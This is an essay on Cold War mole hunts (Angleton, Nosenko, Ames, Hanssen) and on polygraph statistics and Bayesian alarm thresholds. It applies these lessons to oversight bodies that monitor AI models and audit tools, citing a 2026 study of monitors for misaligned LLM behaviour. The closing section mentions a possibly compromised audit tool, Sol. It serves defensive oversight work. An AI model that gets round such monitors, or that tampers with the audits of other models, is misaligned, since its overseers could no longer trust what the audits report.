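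In early 1972, Canadian investigators also gave Golitsyn their security service's files because they believed, correctly, that the service had a spy in it. According to The Intercept's *Wilderness of Mirrors*, he wrote down three names and then settled on Leslie James Bennett, a counterintelligence chief whom Angleton had previously defended. Bennett passed a polygraph test, but the service forced him out. The Canadians later caught the real spy, who had no connection with Bennett.

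### What the suspicion cost

Royden reports that scores of CIA officers had their files reviewed because of Angleton's and Golitsyn's suspicions. In the Soviet division, about 40 officers were suspects and 14 were seriously investigated, according to Time's *Stalking The Red Intruders*. The only grounds, according to Time, were Russian origin or a surname beginning with K. Three senior officials whose careers had suffered later received six-figure compensation. Congress passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family.

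Nosenko's treatment was worse. When the CIA first gave him a polygraph test, in April 1964, the examiner had already been told that Nosenko was a plant and that the test was meant to break his story. His questioners accused him of lying in all his answers. Later reviews found that the charts showed no deception on several important questions, and that poor translation had created some of the supposed lies. Nosenko did lie about his rank and other fairly minor matters. The CIA kept him a virtual prisoner from 1964, and in almost complete isolation from August 1965 to October 1967.

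The theory also endangered a working source. Yuri Loginov, a KGB officer, had been giving the CIA information for more than six years when Angleton decided he was a plant. South African authorities learned that Loginov was a KGB spy, and in 1969 they handed him to West Germany, which traded him to the East in a spy exchange. Time reports that a CIA review in 1979 found him genuine. Bagley has called the case badly misreported.

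The effect on intelligence-gathering is harder to measure. Veterans told Royden and others that suspicion paralysed the CIA's Soviet operations. In a 1968 report, the CIA's inspector general criticised the Soviet division for excessive pessimism and blamed its problems on its preoccupation with Nosenko. Burton Gerber, who worked on Eastern Europe in this period, told Hoffman and Ostermann's conference that the trouble was largely confined to Soviet cases and that Eastern European operations kept producing excellent intelligence.

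Some CIA operations continued even against the Soviet Union, so "paralysed" is too strong if it means that everything stopped. The CIA handled Dmitriy Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, throughout the period, and he became one of its most productive Soviet sources although Angleton believed he was a plant. The CIA also periodically tried to use Nosenko's leads to his two friends. Hart's team did not have time to search the many files that might have shown how often suspicion had stopped an operation.

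Hart's CIA study found that nearly all the agency's valuable Soviet and Eastern European sources up to 1970 had volunteered. By distrusting volunteers, the CIA was therefore likely to turn away the people it most needed. Hart could not tell how many more would have come forward if the agency had treated volunteers better.

The suspicion did not even protect the CIA from every spy. Cram describes two agents who penetrated it while Angleton was in charge: Karl Koecher, who worked for Czechoslovak intelligence, and a long-term agent of Chinese intelligence. Bagley, however, says Koecher's betrayal began only as Angleton was leaving. Angleton raised far too many false alarms about the Soviet services, and Robarge criticises him for concentrating on them and largely ignoring others.

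### What broke the circle

The FBI was the first to withdraw from the HONETOL investigation, in February 1965, because it considered Golitsyn unreliable. Golitsyn had demanded that Hoover take part personally, and Hoover had refused. The FBI broke off all contact with Golitsyn in July 1965, but the CIA continued the investigation alone.

Leonard McCoy, who assessed intelligence reports for the Soviet division, was the most effective dissenter inside the agency. In December 1965 he wrote a 31-page paper that compared Nosenko's specific, valuable information with Golitsyn's often vague leads, and attacked the reasoning behind the case against Nosenko. Murphy rejected it. In April 1967 McCoy bypassed him and wrote to Richard Helms, who now ran the CIA. Helms asked his deputy, Admiral Rufus Taylor, to look into how the case had been handled, and that October Taylor had Nosenko moved to the care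 of the Office of Security.

The Office of Security ended Nosenko's solitary confinement, questioned him again and ran its own polygraph tests. Bruce Solie, one of its officers, then examined questions that evidence could answer, such as whether Nosenko was who he said he was and had held the jobs he claimed. Solie did not need to prove that there was no master plan, which would have been impossible. In October 1968 he concluded that Nosenko was genuine and that the inconsistencies in his story were unimportant. The FBI had reached the same conclusion a month earlier. Nosenko had supplied information on some 2,000 KGB officers and 300 KGB agents or contacts.

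Angleton did not accept the result. In January 1969 he argued that clearing Nosenko would mean repudiating Golitsyn, whom he called a proven, reliable source. He kept his job for almost six more years. William Colby, a later director, was exasperated by the renewed accusations against Murphy and ordered another review of his file, which found nothing. The mole hunt had weakened Angleton's position, but Colby forced him out only in December 1974, after the New York Times had exposed a separate scandal, the CIA's spying on Americans at home.

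Angleton's departure allowed analysts to test the theory properly. According to Hart's CIA study, the Counterintelligence Staff had never written down a complete, documented case, and Angleton had given most colleagues only selected facts, usually in conversation. When analysts examined the staff's data, they found that it did not support his central claims about the KGB. Hart and four other specialists spent about six months on the Nosenko case and found nothing that substantially supported the original doubts.

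An officer named Miles, who had once believed the theory, reached the same conclusion by looking at its predictions. In a memo published by The Intercept, he recalled that he and his colleagues had told critics of the theory that those critics did not have all the facts. He and his colleagues had expected to find KGB sources in the CIA and the wider government, but found none despite an enormous effort. They had also expected Nosenko to undermine Golitsyn's information, which he never did. Believers could use the theory to explain away each new piece of evidence, but they could not explain why none of its predictions had come true after years of searching.

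### The case for Angleton

Bagley never accepted that Nosenko was genuine. He denied that Angleton had changed his mind, and argued in a 2007 book that Nosenko's first approach was a KGB operation to protect spies already in American intelligence. He put 20 questions about the case to his critics and claimed that a single "no" would discredit Nosenko. At Hoffman and Ostermann's conference he added that a former KGB general had told him of being invited to help run the operation. Royden replied that former KGB officers in Moscow were not good sources on such matters.

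The historian Christopher Andrew told the conference that while the CIA was trying to make Nosenko confess, the KGB had him near the top of a list of traitors to assassinate. The KGB could conceivably have kept a false list to protect a plant, but anyone who argues this has returned to the theory that no evidence can refute.

Hart went further and argued that such a plant had always been extremely unlikely. He knew of no case in which the Soviet Union had successfully used an acknowledged Soviet citizen to infiltrate the government of a major non-communist power. This was a good reason to start with a low estimate of the likelihood of a plant, but not to rule one out, since undetected plants would not appear among the known cases. Hart accepted that nobody can be certain that a particular defector is genuine.

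Bagley's claim that critics exaggerated Angleton's personal role is better supported. Angleton insisted that he would have heard Nosenko out and looked for inconsistencies before confronting him. The journalist Edward Epstein, who interviewed Angleton many times, told the conference that Murphy and Bagley had ordered Nosenko's confinement. Helms said that he and McCone had approved it. Robarge lists the claims that Angleton ordered the confinement and that he shut down Soviet operations for years among several well-known stories that are not completely true or cannot be proved. Several senior people made the mistake, and they would probably have made it even if Angleton had been less eccentric.

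Bagley argued that the reaction against Angleton also did harm. He said officers became reluctant to pursue suspicions in case colleagues called them paranoid, and gave sources too much benefit of the doubt. As an example, he said that all the CIA's sources in Cuba later turned out to be under Cuban control. His argument is a serious reason not to conclude from the affair that officers should avoid suspicion, although it is not evidence for Golitsyn's accusations.

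Robarge thinks that outsiders cannot settle the argument over Nosenko while the original case files remain secret, because Bagley's and Hart's studies give incompatible accounts of the same information. MuckRock's *James Angleton and the author of report that "debunked" his work agreed* records that Angleton and others who had worked on the case strongly disputed Hart's findings. But the separate CIA and FBI reviews of 1968 and Hart's study all concluded that Nosenko was a genuine defector. The case against the mole hunt is even stronger, because Karlow, Kovich and Murphy were innocent whether or not Nosenko was a plant.

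### Royden's four lessons

Royden's first lesson is that no counterintelligence officer should have unfettered authority. Karlow's case supports this, since the CIA forced him out after the FBI had cleared him. But Angleton's formal powers had limits. He could not make the FBI pursue his suspects, and Helms and others resisted his claim that Penkovsky was a plant. Much of his influence came from secrecy, because his staff could read the Soviet division's operational files without the division being able to see what his staff was doing.

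Hart excused Angleton's superiors because they had received inaccurate reports. That seems too generous to Helms, who had approved the confinement and could have asked for an outside review much sooner. But his explanation suggests that limiting an investigator's powers will achieve little if the investigator's supervisors cannot see the evidence.

The second lesson is to combine long-serving counterintelligence staff with people who rotate in from elsewhere, particularly in senior posts. Angleton held his post for 20 years, and his successors were able to examine his evidence afresh. But the case only partly supports rotation. Murphy and Bagley came from the operational side of the CIA and accepted the theory anyway, while McCoy challenged it from within their division. Newcomers are useful only if they can reach a different conclusion without depending on the person they are checking, as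 Solie could.

The case most strongly supports Royden's third lesson, that a defector should never see an organisation's information beyond what he himself reported. Golitsyn's one correct lead to a CIA mole came from memory, and the accusations he built from files failed in both the United States and Canada. Even a little information could mislead him. He picked out Karlow after seeing only a list of names, and he formed a new theory about China after a questioner's passing remark. An oversight body runs a similar risk when it asks an AI model to identify the culprit in a set of records, especially if the request implies that there must be one.

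Royden's last lesson is that nobody should make firm intelligence judgements from analytic reasoning without hard facts. The accusations against Kovich and Murphy clearly broke this rule. Nosenko's case had plenty of hard facts, including his exposure of the spy in the British Admiralty, but Angleton's group found ways to discount them. A demand for facts would have helped only if the group had agreed beforehand which facts would change its mind.

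The lesson also applies only to firm judgements. In 1951, after two of Philby's associates had fled, the CIA formally asked Britain to withdraw him from Washington, although it had no proof that he was a spy. It could stop sharing secrets with him without first deciding whether he was guilty.

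## How the FBI missed Robert Hanssen and accused the wrong man

In 1985 and 1986, about ten years after Angleton left, the CIA and the FBI lost nearly every important human source they had against the Soviet Union. Two real moles had caused much of the damage. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the KGB in the spring of 1985, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI offered it his services that October. The FBI did not arrest Ames until 1994 or Hanssen until 2001. Before it identified Hanssen, it became convinced that the mole was Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer. The FBI trusted its own staff too much, which made it more likely to wrongly suspect Kelley.

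Most of the public evidence comes from the inspectors general of the CIA and the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI. These officials investigate their own agencies. Their public reports are mostly short summaries of secret ones, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot check much of the evidence.

### Nearly nine years to find Ames

In June 1985 Ames carried several pounds of CIA messages out of headquarters in plastic bags and gave them to the KGB. His information led to the execution of at least ten CIA and FBI sources. The CIA at first had other explanations for the losses. Edward Lee Howard, a former employee who fled the country that September, had probably betrayed some of the sources. Other sources might have exposed themselves by making mistakes, or the KGB might have broken into the CIA's communications or the American embassy in Moscow.

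By 1988 these explanations looked much weaker. Howard had left the CIA in 1983, so he could not have betrayed operations that began later, and tests of the communications had found nothing. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) found that the FBI's own experts were convinced by then that a mole had caused the losses. Yet the FBI had no team working on the problem, and the CIA's search was at its weakest between 1988 and 1990.

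The FBI had investigated its own losses, but not thoroughly. In 1986 it assigned six agents to a task force after learning that the Soviet authorities had arrested its two best KGB sources. The agents found that as many as 250 people in the FBI's Washington field office alone probably knew about the two men. They did not check whether any of these people had unreported Soviet contacts, a drinking problem or sudden wealth. In September 1987 they reported that they had found no evidence of a current mole in the FBI, without mentioning that they had hardly investigated its staff. AI auditors who report no sign of tampering can mislead their readers in the same way unless they state which tools and records they examined.

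The best lead came in November 1989, when a colleague of Ames told the CIA that Ames had suddenly become rich. He had paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of no more than $50,000. One CIA officer with little training in financial investigation looked into this alongside his other work, and did not write to Ames's banks until June 1992. That August, another member of the search team compared the bank records with Ames's authorised meetings with a Soviet diplomat and found that Ames had usually made a large deposit on the business day after a meeting. The records needed for this comparison had existed since 1987 or 1988. The CIA Inspector General, Frederick Hitz, concluded in 1994 that the failure to staff the financial inquiry properly had by itself delayed Ames's identification by at least two years.

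Even then, nobody on the joint CIA and FBI team suggested that the FBI open an investigation of Ames. Officials waited for the team's final report, which came out in March 1993, about a year late. In it, the team concluded that the KGB had a mole in the CIA, but listed Ames only as one of 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations. The evidence against the 40 was far from equal, though treating them alike may have seemed fair. When the report came out, the FBI squad that was supposed to pursue the suspects had already largely disbanded.

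The FBI's investigation of Ames worked well once it began. Agents searched his household rubbish and in September 1993 found a copy of a note to the Russians. They arrested him in February 1994. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), Ames acknowledged that the KGB had paid him more than $1.8 million by May 1989.

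### Did the memory of Angleton slow the search?

James Woolsey, the CIA's director when the FBI arrested Ames, invoked Angleton in a speech answering the agency's critics. The official reviews give this explanation only limited support. Hitz blamed the delay on a lack of attention from senior managers, too few resources and repeated distractions. He thought these failings reflected a counterintelligence function that had not recovered its legitimacy since Angleton's excesses. But he added that the "Angleton Syndrome" had to some extent become a misleading story that people used to play down the importance of counterintelligence.

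Hitz therefore treated Angleton's legacy as part of the background to the failure. His public abstract gives no example of an officer who held back for fear of starting another mole hunt. The Justice Department's 1997 summary does not mention Angleton. It attributes the FBI's slowness mainly to inattentive managers, poor briefings and a failure to work with the CIA. The FBI was slow even though it had pulled out of Angleton's mole hunt early and so had less reason to fear another. Bagley's argument that the reaction against Angleton made officers too trusting may be partly right, but these reviews do not establish it.

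The reviews contain better evidence that suspecting everyone in charge can protect the real culprit, because nobody with authority feels free to pursue the case. Managers in the CIA's Soviet division told Hitz's investigators that they had not pressed for a faster search because they knew they were suspects and did not want to seem to interfere. Hitz rejected this excuse because the CIA could have put the search under a senior official who was not on the list of suspects. Some FBI supervisors later gave the Justice Department's investigators the same explanation for staying out of espionage cases.

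### What the FBI failed to check about Hanssen

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating ... Robert Philip Hanssen* (2003) divides his spying into three periods. From 1979 to 1981 he sold information to Soviet military intelligence, stopping after his wife caught him reading one of its messages in their basement. From 1985 to 1991 he gave the KGB thousands of pages of secret documents and the names of dozens of sources, at least three of whom the Soviet Union executed. The KGB paid him at least $500,000 in cash, plus three diamonds. He returned to spying in 1999, and the FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

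The Inspector General rejected the idea that Hanssen was a master spy. Hanssen put the KGB's cash in a savings account in his own name, a block from FBI headquarters. In 1993 he approached a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage and said he worked for the FBI and had spied before. The Russians protested to the American government, apparently thinking the approach was an official trick. The FBI investigated but did not identify Hanssen, who followed the investigation on the FBI's computer system.

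The FBI relied on trust. It lacked some basic checks on its staff and carried out others so badly that they were of little use.

| Check | What happened in Hanssen's case | What a proper check could have found |
|---|---|---|
| Background reinvestigation | One in 25 years, in 1996 | Warning signs did emerge, but nobody resolved them |
| Financial disclosure | None | Cash deposits he could not explain |
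| Polygraph test | None | Uncertain, since Ames passed two while he was spying |
| Review of computer searches | None | Repeated searches for his own name and address |
| Record of security breaches | Nothing in his personnel or security file | A long pattern of mishandling secrets |

The people who carried out the 1996 reinvestigation of Hanssen did not interview him or see his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They spoke mostly to references he had chosen, and their job was to collect information, not to analyse it.

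In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He took this and other concerns to a supervisor, who dismissed them. The two men remember the conversation very differently, but the Inspector General believes the supervisor heard enough to justify some follow-up. Later, FBI computer specialists found that Hanssen had tried to install password-breaking software on his office computer. He said he had wanted to connect a colour printer, and nothing happened to him. Each incident on its own could have had an innocent explanation, but the FBI had no central place to record them, so nobody had to explain them all together.

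The most useful evidence was in the FBI's Automated Case Support system, which held its case files from 1995. Hanssen made thousands of improper searches in it. He looked for his own name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to see whether anyone was investigating him. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after an allegation. The Inspector General concluded that a review would have identified Hanssen as someone worth investigating. It might have exposed him before he returned to spying in 1999, though it could not have prevented his worst betrayals, which were over by 1991.

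After his arrest, Hanssen told questioners that he "would never have done it" if he had thought there was a great risk of detection. He said meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him most. His plea agreement required him to cooperate, but that does not make his account of his motives reliable, and the Inspector General did not accept everything he said. Hanssen claimed that guilt and confession to priests had made him stop in 1991. The Inspector General noted that he had stopped just as the Soviet Union was collapsing and the CIA and FBI were starting a new mole hunt that he knew about. This timing supports Hanssen's claim that the risk of detection mattered to him. But he also called spying an addiction, and his approach in the garage was extremely risky, so better checks might not have deterred him every time, though they would still have given the FBI a chance to catch him.

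### The case against Brian Kelley

After Ames's arrest, the FBI looked for another mole, who had reportedly done even more damage. It decided early on that the mole worked for the CIA, and settled on Kelley as its main suspect. The Inspector General, whose public summary does not name Kelley, thought the initial focus on the CIA was understandable given what the FBI knew at the time.

An extensive investigation of Kelley then produced no conclusive evidence against him. This should have weakened the case, but the investigators became convinced that he was guilty. The Justice Department's Inspector General attributes this to Kelley's behaviour, some of which was ambiguous or looked suspicious, and to the investigators' belief that an objective and scientific process had identified him as the leading suspect.

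A systematic process for ranking the people on a list cannot show that the culprit is on it. If each of 100 innocent officers has a 1 per cent chance of matching a mole's profile by coincidence, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will match, even if the real mole works elsewhere. The investigators also risked counting the same evidence twice. They read Kelley's ambiguous behaviour as suspicious partly because the process had picked him, so his behaviour could not independently confirm that the process was right.

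Several senior FBI managers seriously doubted that Kelley was the mole. They pressed the investigators to finish, but often deferred to them and did not challenge the assumptions behind the case. The CIA's team might have provided a check, but the FBI did not treat it as an equal partner.

The FBI eventually sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented Kelley as a significant KGB mole, and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. The report read as if the FBI had no doubts. Some managers who doubted the case expected the prosecutors to turn it down for lack of evidence, and relied on them to correct the FBI's mistake. But the FBI had left out crucial information about gaps in the proof and setbacks in the investigation, so the prosecutors could not properly judge how weak the case was.

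Prosecutors were still reviewing the case against Kelley in late 2000 when the FBI obtained information that identified Hanssen. The FBI later exonerated Kelley. The investigation had already helped bring Hanssen back to spying. In the spring of 1999, he came across documents about it that FBI staff had mistakenly uploaded to the case system, and within a day he knew Kelley's name. Hanssen said he wanted to warn the KGB and so "save" the innocent suspect. The Inspector General accepted this discovery as one of two factors behind Hanssen's return, along with his debts.

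### Why the FBI looked only at the CIA

The FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during the search that ended with Hanssen, even though it believed that the mole had betrayed certain FBI sources and operations, and it had information suggesting that he might work for the FBI. It was reluctant to consider its own staff unless a lead pointed to a specific person. Since it did not routinely review their finances or computer searches, it was unlikely to find such a lead.

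Poor records probably made this bias worse. Mole hunts usually start with a list of everyone who knew about the failed operations. The CIA could produce such a list, and the one the joint team published in 1993 had 40 CIA names. There was no equivalent for the FBI, which controlled its documents so badly that it often could not tell who had seen what. An agency that keeps better records can therefore attract more suspicion simply because investigators have more to work with. An oversight body could make the same mistake with AI tools if it keeps full logs of the assessed model's actions but none of its own audit tool's. It would then tend to blame any discrepancy on the assessed model.

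The FBI trusted its own staff and so left the real mole out of the search, which made a false accusation more likely. Investigators could compare Kelley only with other CIA officers, so they had no chance to notice that Hanssen fitted the evidence better.

### Routine checks and the pursuit of one suspect

The FBI spent enormous resources on Kelley while it neglected search records it already had. A routine review of those records would have covered everyone, so the FBI would not have needed to accuse anybody first, and the results would not have depended on a theory about where the mole worked.

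After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's national security division asked for random polygraph tests, but the most senior officials refused, largely because they feared that innocent employees would fail. That was a reasonable concern about the polygraph, but a much weaker reason to neglect financial records and computer searches, where an investigator can often find out whether an odd result has an innocent explanation. The fear of false alarms did not protect Kelley, a CIA officer, because it applied only to checks on the FBI's own staff.

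Routine checks also fail if nobody connects their results. Before Ames took a polygraph test in 1991, a CIA investigator had thoroughly investigated his background and raised questions about his spending. The examiners never saw her findings or the financial information other officers had gathered. They gave him a standard test, and he passed. Both examiners later said this information could have significantly changed how they tested him.

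Concentrating on one person was not always wrong, since the FBI caught Ames that way. It focused on Ames because he had money he could not account for and his deposits followed his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. When it investigated further, it found the note in his rubbish. The FBI had no comparable evidence against Kelley at the start and found none later, which should have prompted it to look elsewhere.

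### What had changed by 2007

*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that the FBI had made significant progress on most of the office's 21 recommendations from 2003. About 10,000 employees had to file financial disclosure forms in 2006, and the FBI planned to cover all 19,000 with access to the most sensitive intelligence by 2008. The number of people subject to random and periodic polygraph tests rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005, although the FBI carried out only 4,721 security tests in the four fiscal years to 2005. The FBI had also improved the monitoring of its computer systems, but the details were secret.

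Some of the most important changes were late or incomplete. The Inspector General had wanted a unit that did nothing but look for moles inside the FBI. The FBI gave its new unit other duties and defended that decision for several years before agreeing to drop them. It had asked the CIA for an officer to fill a senior post in its counterespionage section, to help keep investigations impartial, but nobody had started yet. It still had no fully working central store of damaging information about employees. Under new federal rules, from March 2005 the FBI no longer interviewed references and neighbours in a reinvestigation unless another source raised a concern.

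The case of Leandro Aragoncillo tested the new arrangements. He gave secrets to Philippine contacts while working in the vice president's office, then passed a polygraph and joined the FBI as an intelligence analyst in July 2004. By September he was searching the case system for information about the Philippines. On 5 November a colleague saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen. She knew his group worked on terrorism, and she reported it to the security officer that day, saying people had become more careful since the Hanssen case.

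The security officer doubted there was a problem. He reasoned that a spy would be unlikely to do this on a screen that anyone walking past could see, and that Aragoncillo had probably had access to more information at the White House. He walked through the office a couple of times, saw nothing unusual, and never considered checking the search records.

In March 2005 the immigration service asked the FBI why Aragoncillo was intervening in the case of a former Philippine police official. The same security officer helped write the report to headquarters, but did not connect it with the earlier warning. Headquarters sent the matter to a different division as possible misconduct. Staff at Aragoncillo's office did not check his searches because they thought they needed permission. When the FBI examined the records that summer, it found that he had regularly searched for his own name, as Hanssen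 had. In about eleven weeks, he had also downloaded or printed 106 documents unrelated to his work. The FBI arrested him in September, ten months after his colleague's warning.

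## Deciding how much evidence should trigger an alarm

An oversight body has to work out how likely it is that a flagged tool or person is compromised, and how likely it must be before each possible response makes sense. The security officer who did nothing about Leandro Aragoncillo had some reason not to act, since most warnings of that kind come to nothing. But even a small chance that Aragoncillo was a spy was enough to justify checking the search records, which would have taken very little effort, though not enough to justify suspending him.

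### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In 1999 the US Department of Energy began to screen staff with the polygraph after intelligence suggested that China had stolen secrets from the department's nuclear weapons laboratories. The polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers questions. As Cumming recounts in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007), Congress extended the programme to thousands more employees, some laboratory staff protested, and the department paid for a review of the science.

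That review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), uses a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies, to illustrate the problem. An agency can make the test "suspicious", so that it catches most spies, or "friendly", so that few loyal people fail.

| | Suspicious setting | Friendly setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
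| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the suspicious setting, the test flags 16 per cent of loyal employees, or about 200 for every spy it catches. The friendly setting clears nearly all loyal employees, but it also clears eight of the ten spies. It classifies more than 99.5 per cent of the workforce correctly, which is less than the 99.9 per cent a test would score by passing everyone.

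The National Research Council advised federal agencies not to rely on the polygraph to screen employees, because neither setting was acceptable and real tests would probably do worse than the example. The example assumes a more accurate test than the evidence supported, and serious spies might learn to control the responses the machine measures. Doctors also screen with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, such as a biopsy, and agencies had no such follow-up for the polygraph. The Council accepted that screening might deter some spies and prompt some confessions. If an agency used the polygraph anyway, a failed test should lead only to further investigation.

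The same test is much more useful when investigators already have suspects. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people tested are guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who fail are guilty, depending on the test's setting. The National Research Council calculated that when the share of guilty people falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000, the number of false alarms for each correct one rises about a thousandfold. The test's accuracy has a smaller effect on that number. The review's appendix, *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, rates accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If two tests each catch half of the guilty, one rated 0.70 gives about six times as many false alarms for each correct one as a test rated 0.90. Auditors may therefore gain more from a good reason to examine a particular tool than from a better detector.

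A pass also proves little. At the suspicious setting, it lowers the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200, and at the friendly setting only to about 1 in 1,200. Yet the National Research Council found that security officials widely believed a pass cleared a person. The council thought three polygraph tests over 15 years would probably not have exposed Hanssen before he had done considerable damage, even if he had not tried to beat them. The FBI's leaders were right to fear false alarms when they refused random polygraph tests after Ames's arrest.

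In 2006 the Energy Department stopped giving employees polygraph tests without a specific cause, except for some random tests. According to Cumming, this cut the number of employees covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. The department also barred adverse decisions about a person's access based on a polygraph result alone.

### How far each flag should raise suspicion

The calculation behind these figures is Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use with odds. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. For each new piece of evidence, an investigator estimates how likely it would be if the suspicion were true, and divides that by how likely it would be if the suspicion were false. The result is the likelihood ratio, and

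new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick gives the example of a foreign army moving troops to a border. If the army is twice as likely to do this when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2, and seeing the move doubles the odds that war is imminent.

At the suspicious setting, 80 per cent of spies and 16 per cent of loyal employees fail the polygraph. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 5 (80/16).

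| Independent failures | Odds of being a spy | Chance of being a spy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 25 to 999 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 125 to 999 | 11% |
| 4 | 625 to 999 | 38% |

Even after four failures, an employee is more likely to be loyal than not. An agency that waited for four failures would also miss most of its spies, because only 41 per cent of them would fail every time.

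The table assumes that the results are independent, so that a loyal employee who failed once is no more likely than any other to fail again. In practice, someone who failed because of nerves will probably be nervous next time. Suppose that half of the loyal employees who failed once would fail a second test, compared with 80 per cent of the spies. The second failure then has a ratio of only 1.6, and the chance of guilt after two failures is 0.8 per cent instead of 2.4 per cent. If everyone who failed once were certain to fail again, the second test would provide no further evidence.

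Auditors face the same problem when they repeat a check with similar AI models. Adding a different kind of evidence helps, though not always by much. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compares ways of detecting misaligned behaviour, using detectors based on a small model, Gemma 2 9B. With false alarms held at 2 per cent, one guard model (a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe) caught 44.1 per cent of the misaligned behaviour, and an ensemble of guard models caught 42.5 per cent. Pairing the single guard model with a detector that measures how unusual a case is compared with normal data raised the figure to 56.3 per cent, but the gain was only about one percentage point when false alarms were held at 0.5 per cent.

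Investigators can also go wrong by letting their existing beliefs affect the ratio. Zlotnick observed that an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be so foolish as to send missiles to Cuba would also tend to disbelieve refugees who reported seeing them. The FBI made the opposite mistake when it took Kelley's ambiguous behaviour as a sign of guilt. Auditors can reduce this risk by estimating how often a sound tool would produce the same odd result before asking whether this tool is sound.

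### When a response is worth its cost

A 2.4 per cent chance of guilt justifies some responses but not others. Let *p* be the chance that a tool or person is compromised, F the loss from acting against a sound one, and M the loss from missing a compromised one. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × F from acting and *p* × M from doing nothing. The two are equal when *p* = F/(F + M), and acting is the better choice when *p* is higher.

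Suppose that the harm from missing a compromise is scored at 1,000, from rerunning a check at 2 and from wrongly suspending someone at 200. These numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios affect the result. A rerun is worthwhile when the chance of compromise is above 2/1,002, or about 0.2 per cent, and suspension when it is above 200/1,200, or about 17 per cent. In the polygraph example, one failure is enough for a rerun, but suspension takes four independent failures because three raise the chance of guilt to only 11 per cent.

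Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains the classic version, in which treatment is worthwhile when the chance of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. If B is M and H is F, the two formulas are identical. Consistent with this, *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

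An oversight body that cannot agree on how bad each kind of error is can start with a proposed threshold and work out the ratio it implies. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a doctor who treats at a 5 per cent risk of disease is implicitly judging a missed disease to be 19 times worse than unnecessary treatment. Similarly, suspension at a 17 per cent probability of influence implies that missing real influence is about five times as bad as a wrongful suspension. People who find it hard to put a number on either error may still be able to say whether that ratio seems right.

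M should include only the loss that the response would prevent. If a rerun would expose only half of compromised tools, M falls to 500 and the threshold for a rerun doubles to 0.4 per cent. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. Many influences on an audit tool may be too slight to change a result. Auditors can allow for this by making *p* the chance of a serious influence only, or by averaging M over serious and trivial cases, but they should not do both.

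The best setting for a detector also depends on what happens after an alarm. If an agency switches the polygraph from the friendly setting to the suspicious one, it catches 6 more spies and flags 1,559 more loyal employees, so only about 0.4 per cent of the extra people flagged are spies. That is enough to justify a quick second check, but far too low to justify suspension. According to a commission that the National Research Council cites, the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers in effect under suspicion, sometimes for years, and devastated morale. A sensitive alarm is practical only if the agency can resolve cases quickly and without penalising people in the meantime.

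### A ladder of responses

Auditors can rank the possible responses, from minor and reversible to disruptive and lasting, and work out a threshold for each. The figures below are again illustrative, with M at 1,000.

| Response | Cost if the tool or person is sound (F) | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the check | 2 | 0.2% |
| Have a person read the original records | 10 | 1% |
| Hold back the affected finding | 50 | 5% |
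| Suspend the tool or the person's access | 200 | 17% |
| Withdraw the tool for good or dismiss the person | 2,000 | 67% |

With the polygraph's ratio of 5 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, one flag is enough for a rerun, two for a human reading and three for holding back the finding. The rule assumes that no further test is available. If a quick check could settle the doubt and the delay would not be dangerous, auditors should normally run the check before they suspend anyone, even if the chance of compromise is already above 17 per cent.

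A temporary measure also makes a permanent one less urgent, because a suspected employee who has lost access to the records can no longer do most of the possible damage. If suspension prevents nine-tenths of that damage, M for the dismissal decision falls to 100 and the threshold rises from 67 to 95 per cent.

The harm from suspending an audit tool depends heavily on whether the auditors have another. If they have a tested replacement ready, the harm from a mistaken suspension might be only 20, and a 2 per cent chance of compromise would be enough to justify suspending the tool. If the tool is the only one that can read the transcripts in time, the harm might be 500 and the threshold 33 per cent. METR's investigators were close to the second case with Sol, so they had good reason to keep using it despite their doubts. An oversight body that prepares a spare tool can reasonably act on much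 weaker evidence.

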